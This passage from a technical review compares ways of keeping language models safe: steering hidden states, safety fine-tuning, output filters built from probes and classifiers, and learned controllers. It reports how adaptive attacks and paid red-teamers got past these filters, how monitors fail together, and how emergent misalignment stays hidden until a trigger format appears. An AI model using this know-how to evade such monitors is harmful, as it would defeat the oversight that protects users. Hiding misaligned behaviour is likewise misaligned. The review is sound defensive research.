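*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Each method had to make Gemma-2-2B or Gemma-2-9B include a concept in its answers to unrelated instructions. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on inclusion of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is 0 if any of them is 0. A separate test measured how well some of the methods detected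 the concept in a text.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering score (0–2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting and fine-tuning beat nearly all the steering methods, though fine-tuning and steering overlap. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, even though it freezes the weights and trains a small change to the hidden states. Their own method, ReFT-r1, trains one direction that is used both to detect a concept and to steer the model towards it.

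The linear probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts but among the worst at steering towards them. This is a concern for safety layers such as LiSeCo, which steers along its own probe's direction. A direction that separates two kinds of text well may have little influence on which kind the model writes.

Better methods have since narrowed the gap. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (*SAEs Are Good for Steering*, 2025) nearly tripled the score of sparse autoencoder features by choosing features for their effect on the output. Jørgensen and Hansen (*Steering LLMs?*, 2026) brought such features close to LoRA's score by labelling them more accurately, but still describe steering with them as "controlled" damage to the model. Wu, Yu and colleagues (*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, 2025) trained steering vectors that came much closer to matching prompting on models with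 2 to 27 billion parameters. When the task was to suppress a concept, which is closer to what a safety layer has to do, their method also withstood attacks in the user's prompt that defeated an instruction to avoid the concept.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison so far, testing 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. Some steering methods now beat prompting on AxBench's own score. The best of these, A-PSR, trains a direction and a gate that uses each token's hidden state to set how strongly to steer along that direction. But when Yang and colleagues included side effects on knowledge, mathematics, safety and other abilities, every steering method with a stronger effect than prompting also did more damage.

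### Circuit Breakers against BarrierSteer

Adding a topic to an answer is a different task from resisting an attack, so a more relevant comparison is Tran and colleagues' test of BarrierSteer against Circuit Breaker, a fine-tuning method from 2024. Circuit Breaker trains a LoRA adapter to divert the hidden states that lead to harmful answers, while a second part of its training objective preserves the model's behaviour on harmless requests. Tran and colleagues trained both methods on the same safe and unsafe examples. Each table cell gives the result in percent with no added defence, with Circuit Breaker and with BarrierSteer.

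| Model | Known attacks succeed | Adaptive attack succeeds | Harmless questions refused | GSM8K accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 / 9.9 / 0.0 | 70 / 56 / 53 | 28.0 / 34.5 / 32.0 | 74.2 / 73.4 / 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 / 30.2 / 0.8 | 74 / 66 / 19.6 | 20.4 / 16.3 / 21.0 | 64.2 / 64.9 / 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 / 6.7 / 1.3 | 72 / 68 / 1.6 | 41.6 / 42.4 / 43.4 | 20.9 / 20.9 / 20.9 |
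| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 / 23.9 / 0.7 | 62 / 49.3 / 24.8 | 27.6 / 26.5 / 29.4 | 24.9 / 26.7 / 13.0 |

Circuit Breaker roughly halved the success rate of known attacks on Gemma but did not change it on Llama2-7B or Qwen2-1.5B. BarrierSteer did much better against known attacks on every model. Under the adaptive attack, BarrierSteer's lead over Circuit Breaker on Gemma is far smaller than the variation between BarrierSteer's own runs.

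Circuit Breaker damaged the models' abilities less than BarrierSteer did. It lowered MMLU accuracy by less than one point on every model and didn't reduce Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K, which BarrierSteer nearly halved. The table shows that a controller can beat one form of safety fine-tuning trained on a fairly small dataset. It gives little evidence of how a controller would compare with the best fine-tuning a large developer could do, and Circuit Breaker might have performed better with more data or different settings.

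### Inputs unlike the training data

Fine-tuning acts on every input, so one might expect it to cope better with unfamiliar ones. Yang and colleagues tested this by training the methods on English examples and then giving Gemma-2-2B instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows how much of the improvement in AxBench's score carried over to these languages, and how far the answers' relevance fell, on a scale from 0 to 2.

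| Method | Improvement carried over | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 100% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 92% | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 92% | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| LoReFT | 79% | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Full fine-tuning | 68% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Difference of means | 46% | 0.27 | 0.61 |

LoRA and A-PSR carried over equally well, although LoRA did less damage. Full fine-tuning did worse than both, but Yang and colleagues tested it on only 13 concepts and the others on 50. The fixed vector did worst. How a method learns its intervention seems to matter more here than whether it changes weights or activations.

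Fine-tuning can also hide a problem while appearing to fix it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful answers. On standard test questions, fewer than 0.4% of the trained model's answers were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string, a format resembling the insecure training examples, the share rose to 22.3%.

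They also tried to repair a model trained only on insecure code by giving it 10,000 examples of good answers. This worked far better, but the model still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, about ten times as often as without it. A controller would also have difficulty with such a model if its examples came only from standard questions, because they would contain hardly any of the hidden states in which the bad behaviour occurs.

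### Steering during training and after it

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are difference-of-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy. To deal with an unwanted trait that fine-tuning produces, a developer can subtract the trait's vector whenever the finished model runs, or add it during training (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

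Adding a vector for an unwanted trait during training reduces the pressure on the weights to produce that trait. Suppose the training examples show the trait at strength 5 and the model starts at 1. Training would normally change the weights until they supply the missing 4. If a vector already supplies it, the weights don't need to change to produce the trait, and the model returns to about 1 when the developer removes the vector. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes a later use of this technique, in which the vector is present for every token during fine-tuning and absent after deployment. The finished model needs no controller, so it avoids a controller's side effects.

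Concept-ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, instead removes, during training, directions associated with the unwanted behaviour, so the model has to learn the task without them. The finished model again runs without intervention. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that this reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model.

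Steering after training has so far repaired less of the damage. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code. For each model, Syed obtained a direction by subtracting the average hidden state before fine-tuning from the average afterwards, then steered against that direction at the last layer. Syed counted how many of 115 answers contained unrequested code. Steering reduced the count from 70 to 32 on Qwen, 83 to 32 on Llama, 55 to 17 on Ministral and 49 to 28 on Gemma. All four models had given only 4 such answers before the fine-tuning.

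Random directions of the same length had much less effect on Qwen, Llama and Ministral, so the repair depended on the particular direction, though this was less clear for Gemma. Directions that Syed translated from one model into another's hidden states often reduced the count too, but random directions could work about as well. An operator would therefore need to derive the direction from the model that needs repair. The test detects stray code rather than harm, so it covers only one symptom of the misalignment.

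Herbster and colleagues measured misalignment more directly in their Llama-3.3-70B model, which had been fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Their mirror rule cut misaligned answers from 40.7% to 20.8%, slightly better than the target rule. The honesty vector came from the model before this fine-tuning, so an operator could prepare one in advance. A developer who still has the original weights could go back to them, so repair by steering is mainly useful for keeping whatever else the model learned from fine-tuning.

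### Training a steering effect into the weights

Distillation lets a developer transfer the effect of steering to the weights even when no edit to the weights reproduces it exactly. Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, make two copies of a model. They freeze one, the teacher, and steer it at every token. The other, the student, writes answers without steering, and they train it to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on the same text. After training, the student runs without the teacher.

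They used this to improve reasoning. Their steering vector was the difference between hidden states from attempts that reached the right answer within a token limit and those from all other attempts. On four mathematics competitions, the average score of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B rose from 67.6% to 71.9%, compared with 70.8% for a standard reinforcement learning method. Random or reversed vectors made the student worse as training went on. SafeSteer applies the same idea to safety, using a teacher steered to be more likely to refuse.

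The teacher could in principle use a feedback or barrier controller, but the student would learn only to imitate the resulting text on its training prompts. A guarantee that the teacher's hidden states stay within a set would not apply to the student.

Steering effects in the weights also may not survive further training. Glass and colleagues edited five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to remove refusal, which lowered the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. When they then fine-tuned the models on a general dataset in which about one in a thousand answers was a refusal, the rate rose to 61%. After RLHF on different data, the refusal rate was still only 7%.

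The weight edit stayed almost completely intact in both cases, but the models had learned to refuse without the direction it removed. A harmful behaviour that a developer had suppressed in this way could presumably return too, and inspecting the edited weights wouldn't reveal it.

### Changing or removing the measure

A controller is easier to adjust than a fine-tuned model. An operator can change its strength between conversations or switch it off for one customer. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes full fine-tuning as hard to reverse. A LoRA adapter, however, is nearly as convenient as a controller because the operator can detach it. Steering has a clearer advantage when a new problem needs a quick response. Yang and colleagues found that difference-of-means steering kept much of its effect with only a few examples, while LoRA and A-PSR needed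 more.

Fine-tuning takes more computation than a controller before the model is deployed and less afterwards. In a coding experiment, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues used about 79 hours of computation on H100 graphics cards to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model, not counting the search for the best layer and strength. The fine-tuned model needs no more computation per token than the original. A controller adds computation for as long as the model is in use, though it can take as little as 2.4 milliseconds per steered token, as BarrierSteer does.

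Who can remove a safety measure depends on who holds the weights. If a company runs the model on its own servers, users can't switch off the controller or the safety training and can only try to get around them with prompts. The company can also keep the controller running after a customer fine-tunes the model through its service. If the weights are public, anyone can run the model without the controller, so it protects only the users of operators who choose to run it. Safety training comes with the weights, so it protects people who use the model as released, but Glass and colleagues note that someone with full access can remove it through further fine-tuning.

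### When to use both

Adding a controller to safety training helps most when the two fail on different requests. If training stops 90% of attacks and the controller stops 90% of the rest, 1% succeed. If the controller instead misses every attack that training misses, 10% succeed, the same as with training alone.

Tran and colleagues' results partly support combining safety training with runtime control, because all four of their models had already been safety-trained and BarrierSteer still made known attacks succeed much less often on each. Their comparison doesn't show how well BarrierSteer would work on a model without safety training, or together with Circuit Breaker.

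Training is better for behaviour that should be the same in every conversation, since it adds no computation per token and doesn't depend on a probe. A controller is more useful for rules that vary between customers, for newly discovered problems and for dangers that a probe can detect but training hasn't eliminated. However, the operator has to retest the controller after every round of fine-tuning. In the models that Glass and colleagues fine-tuned, refusal returned without the direction that had previously produced it, so a probe that read only that direction could have missed the change.

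## Compared with filtering the output

An output filter determines only what reaches the user and does not change the model's computation. Like a controller, it needs a sensor and a rule, but it has very few possible actions, so it is much easier to deploy. Anthropic and Google both run output filters on their public models, and these filters now include probes on hidden states.

### What a filter reads and what it can do

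A filter computes a score for a request, an answer or both, and acts if the score is above a threshold. A text classifier, usually another language model, computes the score from the words. A probe uses hidden states that the model has already produced, so it needs far less computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe reading every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

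Operators usually set the threshold by how many harmless requests they are willing to block. Cunningham and colleagues mostly accept blocking 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) minimise a weighted sum of errors. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare.

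Once the score crosses the threshold, the filter can refuse, stop an answer midway or hand the request to a weaker model. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, hands certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, explain that software developers get a refusal unless they switch this fallback on. If the filter triggers midway through a streamed answer, the user keeps the text already sent and Opus 4.8 continues from there.

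This filter seems to work on cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on them, while the same weights without the safeguards score far higher. But Anthropic deliberately tuned the filter to catch too much. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, put the fallback rate at around 5% of a user's ordinary queries, and Anthropic advises against using the model for professional biology research.

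### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), checked the prompt with one classifier and the answer, as it streamed, with another. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

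Neither classifier received the prompt and the answer together, and some answers look harmless without the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore switched to a classifier that takes both as input and looked for ways to reduce its compute. They paid testers to search for attacks that would get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The first row shows a newer implementation of the 2025 design, with a lower refusal rate.

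| System | Extra computation (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

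In the last system, a linear probe reads all the layers at every token. The software keeps a running average of the probe's scores, so one odd token is unlikely to raise an alarm. Each training label covers a whole exchange, so the training loss gives most weight to the tokens the probe scores highest. This lets the probe rate the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmless without a penalty.

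The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a weighted average of the two scores determines whether the system refuses the exchange. Since the system refuses only 0.05% of all traffic, it allows about 109 of every 110 exchanges that the probe sends on. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation, which fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23% is 0.8%.

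The saving in computation is clearer than the gain in robustness. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the last system and found one serious vulnerability, which didn't work on all eight questions. But they would still have found one or none about 48% of the time if the system's true rate of vulnerabilities were the same as in the row above, and about 12% of the time if it were the same as in the first row. Experts outside the paid programme also found universal attacks on the third system, though this took them a lot of effort and automated tools.

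An attack can succeed and still make the model less useful to the attacker. Two attacks of the kind that got past the 2025 design reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 49% in one case and 32.3% in the other.

Anthropic has kept the two-stage design in later models. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe screens every request to Claude Opus 5 and passes whatever it flags to a second model, which evaluates the input and the output.

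### Google's probes and AASE

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes for Gemini 2.5 Flash that read only the prompt and detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table compares a simple linear probe, the probe they selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to classify the prompts.

| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
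| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages its scores over all the tokens. If 100 harmful tokens score 10 and the other 899,900 tokens in the prompt score −1, the average is still −0.999. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest result, which would be 10 here. Training on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute.

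Kramár and colleagues then combined the selected probe with Gemini. The probe classifies the clear cases alone, and prompts that score between two thresholds go to Gemini. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini, the combination had a lower weighted error than the probe or Gemini alone. They also report a combination that had a lower error than Gemini alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. However, the margins of error are wide, and they say that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in its public Gemini models.

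*AASE* (2026), short for Activation-based AI Safety Enforcement, compares a probe with Llama Guard 3, a text classifier from Meta. The probe detected 88% of harmful cases in 33 milliseconds, while Llama Guard 3 detected 50% in 306 milliseconds. The speed advantage is plausible because the probe adds only 0.002 milliseconds to computation the model does anyway. The detection rates are harder to interpret because an operator can raise the probe's rate by accepting more false alarms. Results at one threshold therefore don't show which method is better at distinguishing harmful text.

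### Refusing and repairing

If the text so far is harmless, a filter can always keep it harmless by discarding the next token and stopping. It doesn't need a model of how the hidden states change or a proof that an intervention on them will be strong enough.

In the earlier system x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k), with u between −1 and 1, x was harmful above 2 or below −2, but a controller could guarantee safety only when x was between −1 and 1. If the operator can check each step before it takes effect, and freeze x whenever the step would take it outside the range from −2 to 2, the system can safely use that whole range.

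Unlike an output filter, an internal controller has no safe fallback. No intervention is known to be safe in every state, and steering vectors added for other purposes can weaken the model's refusal of harmful requests. If the controller malfunctions, turning it off may not be safe either, because the unsteered model may be about to write something harmful.

The filter's safe action, stopping the model, also has limits. It works only if the alarm comes before the harmful text goes out, and Fable 5 doesn't take back what it has already streamed. Stopping an agent can also do damage, for example when it is halfway through moving a company's database.

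A filter also can't repair an answer. If a long reply to a medical question contains one dangerous sentence, the filter has to block the reply, cut it short or let the sentence through. If a model is hiding a security hole from the user, blocking its code review doesn't reveal the hole. The honesty steering of Herbster and colleagues made such a model considerably more honest. CBF-LLM, which rejects individual tokens, can redirect an answer as it forms, but only while some token still passes its test. Sending the question to a weaker fallback model is a compromise, because the user at least gets an answer.

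False alarms do more harm with a filter than with a controller, because a filter blocks the answer, while a controller with the same sensor would change it, perhaps only slightly. Among a million harmless requests, a filter with a false alarm rate of 0.05% would block 500 answers, and one with a rate of 5% would block 50,000.

Filters are easier to test because their decisions are visible and don't affect the text before the alarm. An operator can replay recorded conversations, count the alarms and try a different threshold without generating new answers. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a "shadow deployment", which records what the filter would have done. A controller changes the text once it first intervenes, so each new setting requires new answers and someone to judge them.

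Anthropic encountered the visibility problem when it launched Fable 5. For requests that would help develop frontier language models, the company originally used methods such as steering vectors, altered prompts and light fine-tuning to make the model less effective without telling the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Within 48 hours, Anthropic announced that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 instead.

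In the explanation that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be more robust and will raise more false alarms. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, but the company concluded that it had made the wrong trade-off. Being hidden gives steering a real advantage against attackers, because they don't learn whether they have triggered it. But honest users don't learn this either, and may suspect a safeguard whenever they get a poor answer.

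### Theoretical limits

Some theorems show that a perfect filter is impossible under certain assumptions. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with Rice's theorem, which states that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. So no filter can always tell from a program's code whether the program will do something forbidden. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, though checking real programs is difficult too. The theorem limits internal controllers just as much, since they are also algorithms.

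Glukhov and colleagues' own theorem covers texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation to its output, and that the filter has no information about which transformations the user can reverse. It also counts a text as harmful if the user can recover a harmful text from it. Any text might then be harmful, so the filter has to permit everything or nothing. These assumptions are strong, because real models make mistakes when they transform text, and a filter that reads the whole exchange has more information than the theorem assumes.

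Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography instead. Their main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation, which more processors can't speed up. Under this assumption, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is some language model and some source of harmful prompts such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish the harmful prompts from the harmless ones.

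A related theorem shows that for every language model, there is a second model and a measure of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's harmless ones. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model.

Both results show that such models exist, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the behavior of the model in their main proof may be contrived. The theorems give no estimate of how often a filter on Claude or Gemini will miss something. Ball and colleagues nevertheless conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that judgement has to be part of the model.

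This conclusion gives some support to probes. A fast text filter can't repeat the model's computation, but a probe reads the results of that computation. If the model has decoded a hidden request and is acting on it, its internal states must reflect the request in some form, though the theorems don't show that a simple probe could recognise that form. A probe also can't detect harm that depends on something the model hasn't computed.

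### Two layers that fail together

A controller and an output filter work best together if they miss different attacks, as do a controller and safety training. If the controller and the filter each miss 5% of attacks, an attack gets past both 0.25% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5% of the time if they miss exactly the same attacks.

He and Yu (2026), in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, measure this overlap for AI checkers that approve changes to cloud systems. They use the correlation ρ between two checkers' failures, which is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if they always coincide. If each checker fails with probability p, their definition implies

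P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two checkers each fail 5% of the time (p = 0.05), both fail together 0.25% of the time when their failures are independent, 0.73% when the correlation is 0.1, and 2.6% when it is 0.5. When two checkers come from the same model family and there is no better evidence, He and Yu assume a high correlation, up to 1. In their tests, a single checker approved 18.5% of unsafe changes, while a varied panel in which some members had a veto approved 0.3%.

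If attempts are independent, an attacker who can keep trying needs an average of 400 attempts per success at a 0.25% miss rate and 20 at a 5% miss rate. A persistent attacker will also look for inputs that both layers miss, so average miss rates understate the risk.

When one layer decides what the next one sees, as in Anthropic's and Google's systems, an attack gets through if either layer misses it. If the probe fails to pass 1% of attacks to the classifier, and the classifier misses 5% of the rest, the system misses 5.95%. This arrangement saves compute and reduces false alarms, but it can't catch an attack that the probe scores as clearly harmless.

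A controller and a filter that share a probe fail on nearly the same inputs. If an attack makes the probe score a harmful state as safe, the controller doesn't correct the state and the filter doesn't block the output. Using different thresholds helps only when the score is borderline.

The controller can even cause a filter that uses the same probe to miss harmful text. In the LiSeCo example, the controller lowered the probe's score from 13 to 5. A filter that blocks scores above 6 would stop the answer based on the original score but let it through based on the corrected one, even if the text is still harmful. At a minimum, the filter should read the state before the controller changes it.

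It is better to give the filter a different sensor, such as a classifier that reads the text. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of their probe and a text classifier were more independent than those of two text classifiers, even though the training examples came from the same source. The probe and text classifier together also stopped more attacks than the two text classifiers and used less compute.

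### The Simplex pattern

Control engineers often pair a capable controller they can't fully verify with a simpler one they can. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends this design, called the Simplex architecture, for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. A learned controller normally runs the machine, and a verified safe controller takes over when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour or a broken constraint.

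The monitor has to switch to the safe controller while that controller can still succeed. A trolley moving at 3 metres per second, with brakes that can slow it at 1 metre per second squared, needs 4.5 metres to stop. So the brakes have to take over at least 4.5 metres from the wall, and somewhat earlier if the monitor checks only at intervals. The engineer only has to prove how far the main controller could move the trolley between two checks, not that it drives well.

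In a language model, the controller on the hidden states could make small repairs, with refusal or a weaker model as the fallback. During testing, the operator would record the sizes of the pushes and the hidden states that occurred. The monitor would then switch to the fallback if the controller computed a larger push than any in testing, if the hidden state was far from all those recorded, if a push failed to lower the probe's score, or if a barrier controller's quadratic program had no solution. For example, if answers stayed coherent in testing with pushes up to length 2, a computed push of length 10 would trigger a refusal. The software can check these conditions exactly, without determining whether the text is harmful.

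Fable 5's fallback to Opus 4.8 has a similar structure, but nobody has verified Opus 4.8 as a safe controller, and Anthropic relies mainly on the model being less capable. A refusal is easier to trust as a fallback, but the switch is still the weak point, because an attack that keeps the hidden states within the tested range and the probe's score low triggers none of these checks. The operator therefore still needs a separate classifier that reads the text.

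## When the controller is learned from data

Nobody can write down by hand what a harmful hidden state looks like, so nearly every controller for a language model includes something learned from data. LiSeCo learns only the sensor. The operator sets the limit, and a formula determines the change to the hidden state. BarrierSteer also learns the safe set. Other methods learn the policy, which is the rule that chooses the change.

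An operator can test a sensor on labelled examples without running the controller. Testing a safe set is harder, because the set is useful only if the permitted pushes can keep the model's state inside it. The operator can test a learned policy only by running it inside the model, because its pushes determine which states it must handle later.

### RE-Control step by step

RE-Control uses a value function, a small neural network that estimates from the current hidden state how good the finished answer will be. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024) first have the unsteered model answer each training prompt once. They store the hidden state at each token, and a separate reward model, trained on people's preferences, scores each complete answer.

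They then train the value function V to satisfy the Bellman equation. At the last token, V should equal the answer's reward. At every earlier token, it should equal the average value of the states that could come next:

V(s(t)) = average of V(s(t+1))

If the next token leads to a state worth 8 with probability 0.6 and to one worth 3 with probability 0.4, the current state is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6. In this way, information about the end of the answer reaches the states near its beginning.

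When the model answers a user, the controller starts with u = 0 at each token and repeats the step

u ← u + α∇V(s + u)

where ∇V is the direction in which V rises fastest and α is the step size. Suppose the state is a single number h and V(h) = 4h − h², which has its peak at h = 2. From h = 0 with α = 0.1, two steps lead to 0.4 and then 0.72, and the value rises from 0 to about 2.4. With α = 1.5, the first step overshoots to 6, where the value is −12. Kong and colleagues used 30 steps of size 0.5 per token on Vicuna-7B. They deliberately stop before reaching a peak, to keep the state close to the original.

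The table shows results for Vicuna-7B on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The win rate is how often GPT-4 rated the model's answer above the one people had preferred in the dataset.

| Method | Win rate | Average reward | Hours for the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No control | 57.6% | 5.894 | 0.60 |
| Fixed vector | 64.3% | 5.907 | 0.65 |
| Prompting | 66.0% | 5.913 | 0.69 |
| Controlled decoding | 74.6% | 6.105 | 32.13 |
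| RE-Control | 75.6% | 6.214 | 0.85 |
| RE-Control and prompting | 80.3% | 6.267 | 0.93 |

Controlled decoding scores several candidate tokens at each step and changes their probabilities. It did about as well as RE-Control but took nearly 40 times as long. The win rates come from 300 prompts, so each has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The reward column is weaker evidence, because RE-Control learned its value function from the same reward model. The answers were at most 128 tokens long, and nobody tried to defeat the controller.

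### Newer learned policies

*Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models by importance sampling on pre-logit space* (2025) criticizes the amount of data needed to train the value function, since Kong and colleagues used 349,000 prompts to train it on one dataset. Later methods either use the training data differently or do without a value function.

Pref-CTRL keeps the value function but also trains it on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. One extra term in the training loss widens the gap between the two answers' values, and another keeps the value of the model's own answer close to that of the preferred one. The improvement over RE-Control depends heavily on which model judges the answers. When Ashrafi and colleagues tested Pref-CTRL on Vicuna-7B with a dataset of Reddit questions, the win rate rose from 66.8% under RE-Control to 73.5% with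 a Llama model as the judge, but only from 53.5% to 53.7% with GPT-5.1. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), an ordinary fine-tuning method, reached 56.3% with GPT-5.1 as the judge.

*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang et al., 2026) presents MISVO, a method that learns a new set of steering vectors for each prompt, one for every position in the answer. The model writes several answers, an evaluator scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the vectors to make the tokens of the better answers more likely, then repeats the process with the steered model. In six of seven combinations of model and task, MISVO found answers with a higher reward than the other methods. But it has to generate many complete answers before returning one, which makes it unsuitable for a chatbot that streams its text. An operator with that many candidates could also simply discard the harmful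 ones.

*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) likewise trains changes to the hidden states of a frozen model, with the aim of fitting people's preferences.

### One label for a whole answer

BarrierSteer, for example, gives every token in its training data the label of the whole answer. If an unsafe answer has 500 tokens and only 20 of them contain the dangerous instructions, the other 480 also become examples of unsafe states. The controller may then learn to steer the model away from polite introductions and ordinary explanations.

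This is less of a mistake if the score is a prediction. If a classifier outputs calibrated probabilities, a score of 0.8 early in an answer means that 80% of the training answers that passed through similar states turned out unsafe. RE-Control's value function is such a prediction. But the 80% applies only when the mix of safe and unsafe answers is similar to the training data. In ordinary traffic, where unsafe answers are rare, answers with the same opening might turn out safe 99% of the time.

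A correct prediction is not always enough to choose the right action. *Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) shows this with a small neural network that moves through a grid to a goal by an upper or a lower route. The researchers labelled every step of each successful run with the route taken, then built a difference-of-means vector for the upper route. Steering with this vector had no useful effect, as the network took the upper route 41% of the time, compared with 43% without steering.

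The network's hidden state at the fork is the same whichever route it then takes, so the difference between the two groups is zero at the only point where the choice is made. The vector comes entirely from later squares and therefore represents having taken a route rather than choosing it. Poupart and colleagues instead compute how the hidden state at each step affects the probability of the action taken, and weight this effect by the run's outcome. Their vector raised the share of runs on the upper route to 82%, close to the 86% from fine-tuning.

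A language model also has forks, where random sampling from a single hidden state may pick "Sure" on one run and "Sorry" on another. The problem is probably milder in language models, because their states contain information about the earlier text and difference-of-means vectors affect refusal in practice. Even so, the AxBench results for linear probes suggest that detection and steering need separate tests.

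### Improvements that exist only in the score

Any learned score has errors, and a controller that looks for high scores will tend to select states whose scores are too high. Suppose 100 hidden states are equally safe, and the score of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the state with the highest score will look about 2.5 points safer than it is, or about 4.9 points if there are a million states to choose from. Gradient steps move toward higher scores, so they can reach such errors much faster than trying states at random.

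Kong and colleagues observed this when they increased the number of gradient steps. The reward rose, fell and rose again, while measures of the text's variety and its relevance to the prompt dropped to nearly zero. The win rate as judged by GPT-4 eventually fell too as the controller spent more time on each answer. Ashrafi and colleagues found a milder version of this when they trained Pref-CTRL on Reddit questions without the term that restrains the model's own scores. Vicuna's win rate was 72.2% according to the Llama judge but 50.2% according to GPT-5.1, lower than RE-Control's.

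In these cases, the text got worse in ways that other measures could detect. A safety score's failures could be harder to notice, because the text could be fluent and relevant but still harmful. An operator should therefore evaluate the controller with a classifier that was not used to train it, preferably one that takes the text as input.

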